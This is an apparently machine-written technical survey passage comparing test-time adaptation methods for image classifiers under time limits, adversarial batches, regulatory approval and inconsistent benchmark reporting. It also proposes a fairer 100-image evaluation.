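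AR-TTA beat the unadapted model by only 0.9 points on CLAD-C and 0.3 on SHIFT-C, and it did not improve the class average. It gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points in simulated fog by day, at dusk and at night, but lost up to 1.2 points in some milder conditions. These modest results are a more believable guide to what adaptation offers a vehicle than the 30-point gains on ImageNet-C.

Sójka and colleagues conclude that results on artificial corruptions predict practical performance poorly. Their results support this, but CLAD-C differs from the benchmarks in having both milder changes and consecutive images that resemble each other. Running the same methods on shuffled CLAD-C images would show how much of the loss comes from image order alone.

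### A stream that does not wait

In a standard test, a method can take a minute over each batch without losing accuracy. In *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, Alfarra and colleagues (2023) instead deliver a new batch as soon as an unadapted network could have classified the last one. A method that takes $r$ times as long adapts to only one batch in every $\lceil r\rceil$ ($r$ rounded up). A second copy of the network classifies the batches that arrive in the meantime, using the latest adapted weights if the method keeps them.

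They also tested a stricter version for systems that can run only one network, in which the software guesses at random while the network is adapting. The table gives mean error in per cent for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with a reset before each corruption. SHOT makes individual predictions confident while keeping the predicted classes varied.

| Method | Stream waits | Stream does not wait | Only one network |
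|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| New statistics, blended with old | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| EATA | 52.0 | 55.6 | 85.3 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 63.4 | 92.6 |
| Tent | 57.3 | 61.6 | 87.0 |
| SHOT | 59.9 | 59.1 | 89.7 |

When new images keep arriving while a method is still adapting, SAR falls from second place in the table to fourth, and SHOT rises from fourth to second. Tent adapts to only a third of the batches. EATA stays first because it decides which images to skip before computing any gradients. With only one network, every method that computes gradients does worse than the unadapted classifier, and replacing the normalization statistics works best.

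Skipping batches can also prevent damage. Alfarra and colleagues joined all the corruptions into one stream, without resets, and put the clean images at the end. When the stream waited for them to adapt, Tent and SHOT adapted too closely to the early corruptions and became much worse on clean images. When it did not wait, they took fewer steps and were competitive with the methods that select images. The standard test, in which the stream waits, can therefore overstate both the forgetting and the accuracy that a method would show on a slow computer.

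### Tempora: deadlines, delays and budgets

Alfarra and colleagues tied the speed of the stream to the speed of the network, so a slower network got a slower stream. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) used times in milliseconds instead. It tested nine methods with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, in batches of 64 on an Nvidia RTX 4080, a desktop graphics card. Classification without adaptation took 38.7 ms per batch.

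They score the methods in three situations. Under hard deadlines, batches arrive at a fixed rate, and any that the software skips score zero. The score is therefore the share of batches served times the accuracy on them. In interactive use, the software serves every batch but a late answer is worth less. With $d$ for the delay beyond plain classification, $T$ for the response time at which an answer loses half its value, and $\lambda=39.9$ ms for the time allowed for plain classification, the value is

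$$\kappa=\frac{1}{1+d/(T-\lambda)}.$$

Tent takes 97.1 ms per batch, a delay of 57.2 ms. If $T$ is 50 ms, its answers keep 15% of their value, but if $T$ is one second, they keep 94%. The third situation is a fixed budget of extra computing time, as on a drone with a limited battery. When the budget runs out, adaptation stops and the network keeps running without further changes.

The table shows results from the strictest version of each test, averaged over the 15 corruptions. CMF is a gradient-based method from 2024, and SHOT-IM is a variant of SHOT. All figures except the times are accuracies or time-adjusted scores, in per cent.

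| Method | Time per batch, ms | No time limit | Batches every 39.9 ms | Half value at 50 ms | One second of extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| New statistics | 41.1 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9 | 16.6 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| EATA without its penalty | 97.7 | 48.4 | 18.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| SHOT-IM | 121.0 | 42.4 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 32.2 |
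| CMF | 160.1 | 49.1 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| SAR | 195.2 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Without a time limit, CMF had the highest average accuracy and won on ten of the 15 corruptions. With time limits, it lost 211 of 240 comparisons (16 limits for each of the 15 corruptions), and in 79 of them it did worse than no adaptation. EATA without its penalty won none of the untimed comparisons but 103 of the timed ones, mostly under moderate limits. At the fastest rate, SAR served only a fifth of the batches, so even with perfect accuracy on those it would have scored below the new-statistics method.

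Measurements of SAR's speed relative to Tent disagree. Niu and colleagues measured 115 seconds for 50,000 images, against 110 for Tent, but on the RTX 4080 SAR took twice as long as Tent. The two tests used different networks and graphics cards, and SAR may have skipped a different share of images in each. Engineers should time a method on their own hardware before relying on either figure.

The near-zero scores in the last column have a different cause from the others. Most gradient-based methods used up one second of extra computing within about 20 batches, and the frozen network then scored 0.1%, no better than guessing. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to the running normalisation statistics, which were computed from too few batches. SHOT-IM kept the source statistics and did not fail. The collapse therefore comes from how the software freezes the network, and an engineer could probably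 prevent it by continuing to use batch statistics.

With more time, the usual rankings return. When batches arrived four times more slowly, the average rank correlation with the untimed results rose from −0.19 to 0.97. A vehicle with one camera may well have enough time. At 30 frames a second, a batch of 64 takes 2.1 seconds to fill, and SAR would need less than a tenth of that time on the RTX 4080. At full load, the same card would serve about 53 cameras. But a small onboard computer is much slower. When Sreeram and colleagues tested a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, the best-performing methods changed again, because gradient computations run less efficiently on such processors.

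Hard deadlines in these tests also penalise skipping more than a video stream would, because the images are shuffled and a skipped object does not reappear in the next one. Neighbouring video frames usually show the same objects, so a vehicle that skips three frames in four still sees a lorry a tenth of a second later.

Designing for speed from the start helps too. In *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, Colomer, Dovesi and colleagues (2023) adapted a network that labels every pixel of a road scene at almost 30 frames a second. This task is harder than classifying whole images, and the cameras face the same weather.

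### Frames missed while DIRA-SS retrains

DIRA-SS adapts in one block instead of a little with each batch. Ghobrial and Eder measured three to six seconds of retraining, or 90 to 180 frames at 30 frames a second. Collecting 100 consecutive frames takes another 3.3 seconds. If the software detects the fog immediately, the new weights are ready about 190 to 280 frames after the fog begins. A vehicle moving at 100 km/h travels 175 to 260 metres in that time.

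Whether this delay is tolerable depends on how long the fog lasts. It takes up less than 2% of a ten-minute fog, but between a fifth and a third of the 30 seconds a vehicle needs to cross a fog bank.

The vehicle must also keep classifying while it retrains. If it has the memory and computing power to run the old network during retraining, it can keep making predictions, though without the improvement until retraining ends. That is acceptable if the old network is accurate enough for a few seconds of slower driving. If one processor has to do both jobs in turn, the vehicle has no classifier for up to six seconds, which is acceptable only when it is stationary or another sensor can take over. Using five images would shorten the collection to a sixth of a second but reduce accuracy somewhat.

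### Malicious images in the batch

An ordinary classifier treats each image separately, so a malicious image can only affect its own prediction. Adaptation removes this protection. Wu, Jia and colleagues showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) that a few malicious images can change the predictions for untouched images in the same batch.

Attackers can interfere with adaptation mainly through batch normalisation. In a batch of 200 foggy images, a channel might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so normalisation turns a strong activation of 2 into +2. If ten of the images instead produce activations around 11, the mean rises to 1.5 and the standard deviation to 2.24. The same activation of 2 then becomes +0.22, which removes most of the channel's evidence for the object it responds to. An attacker can choose images that shift many channels together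 in a way that favours a particular wrong class. If the method also updates weights, the attacker can influence those updates through the gradient.

Wu and colleagues tested six adaptation methods at severity 3 in batches of 200. The attack succeeded if the network assigned one chosen image to one chosen wrong class. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

| Benchmark | Malicious images | New statistics | Tent | Lowest of the six methods |
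|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 25.9 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 92.8 | 83.9 | 82.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 80.8 | 75.7 | 57.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 99.5 | 98.7 | 92.8 |

A different version of the attack, meant to damage every prediction, raised the error for new statistics on the untouched ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0% with 20 malicious images per batch. When Wu and colleagues disguised 20 malicious images as ordinary foggy pictures, the targeted attack on new statistics still succeeded 84% of the time.

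These figures are for an attacker who knows the network's current weights and can see the other images in the batch. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this would be difficult in practice. The danger is greatest for an online service that puts uploads from many users into one batch. A vehicle's images all come from its own cameras, so an attacker would have to tamper with the cameras or place something in front of them.

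The defences reduce the risk but don't remove it. Wu and colleagues replaced the source model with one trained to resist malicious images. This cut the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C by about 80% with eight malicious images, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. On a model trained this way, giving the stored source statistics a weight of 60% lowered the success rate of an attack with 20 malicious images to about 20%, with little loss of accuracy on corrupted images. Another defence uses only source statistics in the last few layers, where the attack shifts the statistics most.

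The same blending also helps with small batches and mild shifts, so it is a sensible default for a vehicle. RoTTA's running average should also limit the influence of a single batch, though an attacker could still influence it gradually over many batches. Processing each image separately with layer normalisation and fixed weights prevents both kinds of influence, but the model then no longer adapts.

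### Approving a model that changes

Once a vehicle's classifier adapts, its earlier safety tests no longer cover it, because no engineer has tested the new weights. Two vehicles that left the factory with identical software can end up with different classifiers because they drove on different roads. Ghobrial and colleagues want to avoid taking vehicles out of service for retraining, but retraining in a workshop also gives engineers a chance to test the new weights before anyone relies on them.

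The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for systems that keep learning after sale. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Road vehicles and aircraft mostly fall under their own approval laws, and legislators are to take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules under those laws.

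Changes are easier to specify in advance for some methods than for others. If a method updates only the normalisation statistics, the manufacturer can state this, set a permitted range for each statistic, and guarantee a return to the stored values. CoTTA changes every weight, so the manufacturer can specify little except the procedure. Even with narrow limits, no test can cover every network that could result. A ResNet-50 has about 53,000 normalisation statistics, and allowing each only two values would give $2^{53{,}000}$ networks.

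The manufacturer can instead test the adaptation procedure on the vehicle's own computer, using long streams of ordered frames that include changing weather and returns to clear roads. Such tests would estimate how often the adapted network falls below the source model and how long it takes to recover. Under a stricter design, the manufacturer would store a few adapted versions, one for each kind of weather, and test every one before sale. The vehicle would choose only among these approved networks, so it could not adapt to unforeseen conditions.

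## How the methods compare on corruption benchmarks

An engineer choosing among these methods needs to know what each one requires as well as how it scores. The image counts in the table are rough and give the number of images processed by the time most of the published gain had appeared.

| Method | What it updates | Learning signal | Images needed | Preparation before deployment | Protection of source accuracy |
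|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT, standard | Shared layers | Rotation angle | One | Joint training on both tasks | Original weights return after every image |
| TTT, online | Shared layers | Rotation angle | Thousands | Joint training on both tasks | None |
| New statistics (NORM) | Normalisation means and variances | None, it only measures | 16 to 32 | None | Weights stay fixed |
| DUA | Running means and variances | None, it only measures | About 25 | None | Weights stay fixed |
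| DIRA | All weights | Correct labels | Up to 100 | Fisher information from the training set | Penalty, stored copy |
| DIRA-SS | Shared early layers, rotation branch | Rotation angle | 5 to 100 | Fisher information, two epochs for the branch | Penalty, stored copy |
| Tent | Scale and shift parameters | Confidence | Thousands | None | None |
| EATA | Scale and shift parameters | Confidence on selected images | Thousands | Importance values from a few hundred clean images | Penalty |
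| CoTTA | All weights | Predictions of an averaged teacher | Thousands | None | Random restoration |
| RDumb | Scale and shift parameters | Confidence on selected images | Thousands | None | Full reset every 1,000 steps |

Replacing the batch normalisation statistics and DUA both need only a few images, because they estimate just a mean and a variance per channel. DIRA and DIRA-SS also need only a few images, but engineers must first prepare them using the training set. Tent doesn't need this preparation, but it takes many small steps to improve on replacing the statistics. Replacing the statistics therefore requires the least overall and should be the baseline that other methods have to beat, though it only works in networks with batch normalisation.

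Reloading a stored copy of the original model fully restores source accuracy with any method. For most methods, it is unknown how much source accuracy is lost before the reload. Researchers have measured accuracy on clean images after adaptation to corrupted ones for Tent and EATA, and for DUA on an object detector, but the main papers on TTT, DIRA-SS and CoTTA don't report it.

### DIRA-SS against four other methods

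Ghobrial and Eder compare DIRA-SS with other methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, using a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the corruptions and the mean over all 15.

| Method | Motion blur | Snow | Frost | Contrast | Elastic | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10.2 | 10.5 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| TTT | 13.5 | 17.1 | 17.9 | 14.4 | 20.9 | 16.4 |
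| DUA | 15.3 | 22.2 | 21.6 | 4.1 | 27.8 | 21.8 |
| NORM | 20.0 | 29.4 | 18.5 | 10.2 | 26.5 | 22.7 |
| DIRA-SS | 16.4 | 26.2 | 26.6 | 7.5 | 35.7 | 23.9 |
| DIRA, with labels | 18.7 | 26.6 | 27.2 | 9.2 | 35.7 | 24.7 |

DIRA-SS is reported to outperform the existing unsupervised methods while using only 100 images. It has the highest mean accuracy of the methods without labels, but its lead over NORM is narrow and comes entirely from frost and elastic distortion. DIRA-SS beats NORM on eight of the 15 corruptions and loses on the other seven. It beats DUA on ten.

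Labels help a little but consistently. DIRA beats DIRA-SS on 13 corruptions, ties on elastic distortion and loses only on pixelation.

### Where the other rows come from

Ghobrial and Eder took their scores for TTT, NORM and DUA from the DIRA paper rather than running the methods themselves. In that paper, Ghobrial and colleagues had compared those scores with the results of labelled DIRA. All 45 scores for the three methods match the ones that Mirza and colleagues published with DUA, once errors are converted to accuracies.

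Contrary to the caption in the DIRA-SS paper, the methods in the table did not all start from the same trained network or receive the same number of images. Mirza and colleagues gave DUA 100 images, but they state that the other methods adapted on the complete test set, which has 50,000 images per corruption.

The TTT row is identical, on all 15 corruptions, to the results that Sun and colleagues reported for standard TTT, which resets after every image. This version therefore learned from only one image at a time, not from 100 or 50,000. The TTT results for CIFAR-10-C in the DUA paper have the same origin. Mirza and colleagues list a mean error of 31.4%, and 14 of the 15 scores behind it equal those of standard TTT. The score for snow is 29.9% instead of 23.9%, probably because of a copying mistake. Online TTT had a mean error of 20.4% on CIFAR-10-C.

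TTT also could not have started from the off-the-shelf ResNet-18 used for DIRA-SS, because that network has no rotation branch and was never trained on the rotation task. Sun and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18 with group normalisation. Mirza and colleagues write that they used an off-the-shelf ResNet-18 from PyTorch for ImageNet-C, and that all the results use a ResNet-18 backbone. The network behind the TTT row matches that description only in its architecture, but in the later papers the description may have been taken to mean that every method started from the same weights.

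The mismatch distorts the apparent effect of TTT. The table compares the published accuracies, in per cent, with those of the network that TTT actually started from.

| Network | Contrast | Brightness | Pixelation | JPEG | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf ResNet-18, unadapted | 2.8 | 48.9 | 23.1 | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| TTT's own ResNet-18, unadapted | 11.0 | 45.3 | 19.7 | 22.9 | 14.4 |
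| The same network with standard TTT | 14.4 | 47.0 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 16.4 |
| The same network with online TTT | 35.3 | 58.3 | 47.8 | 44.3 | 33.7 |

TTT seems to lower accuracy under brightness changes, pixelation and JPEG compression when compared with the off-the-shelf network, but it raised accuracy on all three compared with its own network before adaptation. Its gain under reduced contrast shrinks from 11.6 points in the first comparison to 3.4 in the second.

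Online TTT averages 33.7%, nine points higher than labelled DIRA. That score comes from a stream of 50,000 images, so it does not show that online TTT would outperform DIRA with only 100 images. But if a comparison gives NORM the complete test set, it should use the online version of TTT.

### What the unequal numbers of images change

DIRA-SS scored 1.2 points more than NORM with 0.2% of the images. This is probably less impressive than the unequal budgets suggest, because the extra images likely gave NORM only a small advantage. Schneider and colleagues found that the benefit of new statistics nearly levels off after 16 to 32 images, so NORM might lose little if it had only 100. It might even score higher, because with a small sample the software could blend in some of the source statistics, which NORM ignores.

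More seriously, NORM's scores may be too low. In this comparison, new statistics add 8.9 points to source accuracy. On a ResNet-50 at the same severity, they added 13.5 points in tests by Sreeram and colleagues and 15.5 in tests by Niu and colleagues. The networks differ, so the gains need not match, but a gain of 11 points here would have put NORM ahead of labelled DIRA.

Some of the individual scores also look wrong. In the results by Mirza and colleagues, NORM's accuracy on snow rises from 23.1% at severity 4 to 29.4% at severity 5, even though the corruption is stronger, while its accuracy on frost drops from 29.1% to 18.5%. Someone may have swapped the two scores at severity 5. Swapping them back would change neither NORM's mean nor the number of corruptions on which DIRA-SS beats it. On CIFAR-100-C, NORM's error under defocus blur is 60.9% at severity 3, but 36.3% at severity 2 and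 41.1% at severity 4. Given these apparent errors, NORM would need to be rerun to confirm a lead of 1.2 points.

The comparison leaves out Tent, EATA and SAR. All three would probably lead it if they could adapt to the full test set, but it is unclear whether they would with only 100 images. Under Gaussian noise, Tent did no better after a single pass over 256 images than re-estimating the normalization statistics alone. DIRA-SS makes ten passes over its images, and no published comparison of the two methods gives Tent as many.

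### Studies that agree and studies that do not

A comparison is much more reliable when one team runs every method on the same network, images and protocol. Zhao and colleagues did this early on with TTAB, a benchmark of ten methods presented in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023). They found that a method's settings are very hard to choose, because each batch changes the network used on the next one. They also found that the benefit of adaptation depends heavily on the network being adapted, and that no method handles every common kind of shift.

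The table uses later studies to check whether such results repeat. It gives mean accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, where each method adapts to the whole test set for one corruption and resets before the next. Alfarra and colleagues also tested streams that keep supplying images while a method adapts, but their scores here come from their ordinary test, in which new images arrive only after the method has finished adapting.

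| Method | Niu and colleagues | Alfarra and colleagues | Sreeram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.2 |
| New statistics | 33.5 | 33.3 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 42.6 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| SAR | – | 43.8 | 44.1 |
| EATA | 47.8 | 48.0 | – |
| EATA without its penalty | 48.1 | – | 48.4 |

The studies agree to within 0.3 points on the methods that compute gradients. Sreeram and colleagues used a single random seed and every method's default settings, so the close match suggests that neither choice matters much under this protocol. The results for new statistics vary more, probably because the studies in the first two columns blend in some source statistics and the third does not. This table gives the best-supported ranking available for these methods. The ranking applies to batch-normalised ResNets with 50,000 shuffled images, and it changes under time limits.

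The agreement disappears when the network carries its changes from one corruption to the next. Maharana and colleagues collected scores for this continual test from original papers and earlier benchmark studies, without rerunning the methods. The next table shows these scores beside two experiments, again with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Wang and colleagues averaged over ten orders of the corruptions, while Press and colleagues joined the 15 corruptions end to end. Accuracy is in per cent, and scores are comparable only within a column.

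| Method | Maharana and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Press and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 17.6 | 18.0 |
| New statistics | 34.8 | 27.9 | 31.5 |
| Tent | 37.5 | 33.5 | 15.6 |
| EATA | 41.2 | – | 41.8 |
| CoTTA | 43.8 | 37.0 | 34.0 |

CoTTA beats EATA by 2.6 points in the collected scores but loses to it by 7.8 points in the experiment by Press and colleagues. Tent either improves on new statistics or falls below the unadapted network, depending on the source. CoTTA's collected score is 6.8 points higher than the one its designers, Wang and colleagues, published. EATA's is 6.8 points lower than the 48.0% that its designers, Niu and colleagues, measured without resets. Using the designers' figures would reverse the order of the two methods. Small differences in software, batch order and stream length can grow over a continual test, so a ranking assembled from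 several papers deserves little trust.

Maharana and colleagues caution that some of their conclusions depend on the benchmark. They attribute part of the success of teacher-student methods on CIFAR-10-C to the standard test's large, well-mixed batches of 200 images. Only some methods have scores on less regular streams, and those scores are generally worse.

### The network can matter more than the method

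The papers on TTT, DUA and DIRA report results for four versions of the unadapted ResNet-26, with mean errors of 34.6%, 40.4%, 46.5% and 49.2% on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. The network with 34.6% error uses group normalisation, but even the other three span nearly nine points. Two methods can therefore report the same final error even if one improved its network far more. Ghobrial and Eder recognise this problem, and on the CIFAR benchmarks they compare DIRA-SS only with the source model and labelled DIRA.

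Mirza and colleagues tested DUA on two networks, and its final accuracy depended heavily on which network it started from. On CIFAR-10-C, DUA raised a ResNet-26 from 50.8% accuracy to 73.2%. A wide 40-layer ResNet, supplied with Tent's official software, reached 81.7% without adaptation. DUA raised that network to 87.9% and Tent raised it to 87.7%. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent did better, reaching 64.0% compared with 62.4% for DUA.

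The ranking of DUA and NORM also reverses between benchmarks in the same paper. On ImageNet-C, NORM is more accurate at all five severities, by 0.9 to 1.8 points, while on CIFAR-10-C, DUA is more accurate at all five, by 6.1 to 6.9 points. The reversal may be due to the networks, the number of classes or how NORM was run, but the results don't show which.

Changes made before deployment can reduce error more than the adaptation itself. Over all corruptions and severities of CIFAR-10-C, Sun and colleagues' jointly trained network had an error of 22.8% without adaptation, against 28.6% for an earlier version of the same idea, which used a network four times larger. They attribute the improvement to group normalisation and to splitting the two branches earlier. At severity 5, standard TTT lowered their network's error by only a further 2.3 points.

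Rankings across architectures are even harder to interpret. In the results collected by Maharana and colleagues, the lowest CIFAR-10-C error is 12.6%, for Continual-MAE, which trains a vision transformer to reconstruct hidden patches. The lowest error on the standard wide ResNet is 13.9%, for RMT, a teacher-student method. The table includes the ResNet's unadapted error (43.5%) but not the transformer's, so readers cannot tell how much Continual-MAE improved its network.

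*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) applies similar scrutiny to vision-language models, which match pictures with written descriptions. It presents the test images in a fixed order and states how each method alters them. Under these conditions, recent methods improved accuracy only marginally, and methods did not transfer well between models pretrained with different objectives. Most methods benefited from describing each class with several text templates. These models differ too much from ResNets for the scores to apply to both, but the small improvements are a reason to expect some published gains to shrink in a controlled test.

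### Settings chosen on the test corruptions

Tuning can decide a close comparison. Ghobrial and colleagues report that their learning rate and penalty strength were close to optimal for the datasets they tested, and DIRA-SS uses the same values. Mirza and colleagues chose DUA's momentum decay rate by trying several values on CIFAR-10-C, then used that rate throughout. Neither team reports tuning on the benchmark's four extra corruptions. Tuning on the test corruptions probably gives only a modest advantage to methods with one or two settings, but DIRA-SS leads NORM, which has almost nothing to tune, by only 1.2 points.

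Poor settings also hurt results. For example, a threshold meant for ImageNet almost completely stopped EATA from adapting on CIFAR-10-C. A fair comparison requires tuning each method separately, with equal effort and without using the test corruptions.

Most papers' main tables report results at corruption severity 5, which also makes the headline gains larger. In tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha, Tent raised the source model's accuracy by 4.0 points at severity 1 and by 24.9 points at severity 5.

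### A fair test with 100 images

None of these comparisons answers the question that matters for a vehicle entering fog, which is how the methods rank when each has the same 100 images. A suitable experiment on ImageNet-C would be cheap:

1. Every method starts from the same off-the-shelf ResNet-18. TTT needs its own jointly trained network, so its results go in a separate table beside that network's unadapted score.
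2. For each corruption, the software draws 100 images at random and gives the same ones to every method. It repeats this with 20 different draws.
3. Researchers tune each method on the four extra corruptions, with the same number of trials, and then fix the settings.
4. Each method may pass over its 100 images up to ten times. The report includes the time this takes.
5. Adaptation then stops. The software computes the normalisation statistics from the 100 images and freezes them with the weights.
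6. The frozen network classifies the other 49,900 corrupted images, and then the clean versions of those same images.

The fifth step freezes the statistics because NORM and Tent normally recompute them from every batch they classify. Otherwise, a method could adapt to 100 images and still learn about the corruption from thousands more during scoring. For the clean images, frozen statistics also simulate a vehicle leaving fog before its software has detected the change.

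The comparison should include the unadapted network, new normalization statistics (both alone and blended with the old ones), DUA, Tent, EATA, SAR and DIRA-SS, with labelled DIRA to show what labels add. It should also include a run of DIRA-SS with fixed weights, where only the statistics change. The tests should cover severities 1 and 3 as well as 5, because adaptation most often does harm under mild corruption.

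With 49,900 scored images and an accuracy near 24%, the sampling error of a single score is about 0.2 points. All methods classify the same images, so the differences between their scores would have a smaller sampling error. The experiment could easily confirm or rule out a lead of 1.2 points. A second version of the experiment should draw the 100 images from only five classes, to imitate consecutive frames from one street.

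Clean accuracy can change which method is preferable. Suppose a share $q$ of the frames arrives after the fog has cleared but before the vehicle reloads its source weights. With $A_T$ for accuracy in fog and $A_0$ for accuracy on clean images, the average accuracy of the adapted network is

$$(1-q)\,A_T+q\,A_0 .$$

In a hypothetical example, one method has 27% accuracy in fog and 58% on clean images, while another has 25% and 68%. The first has higher overall accuracy only if $q$, the share of clean images among those the adapted model classifies, is below one sixth. A table of fog accuracies alone would rank the first method higher for every vehicle, even one whose software is slow to detect that the fog has cleared and so uses the adapted model on many clean images.
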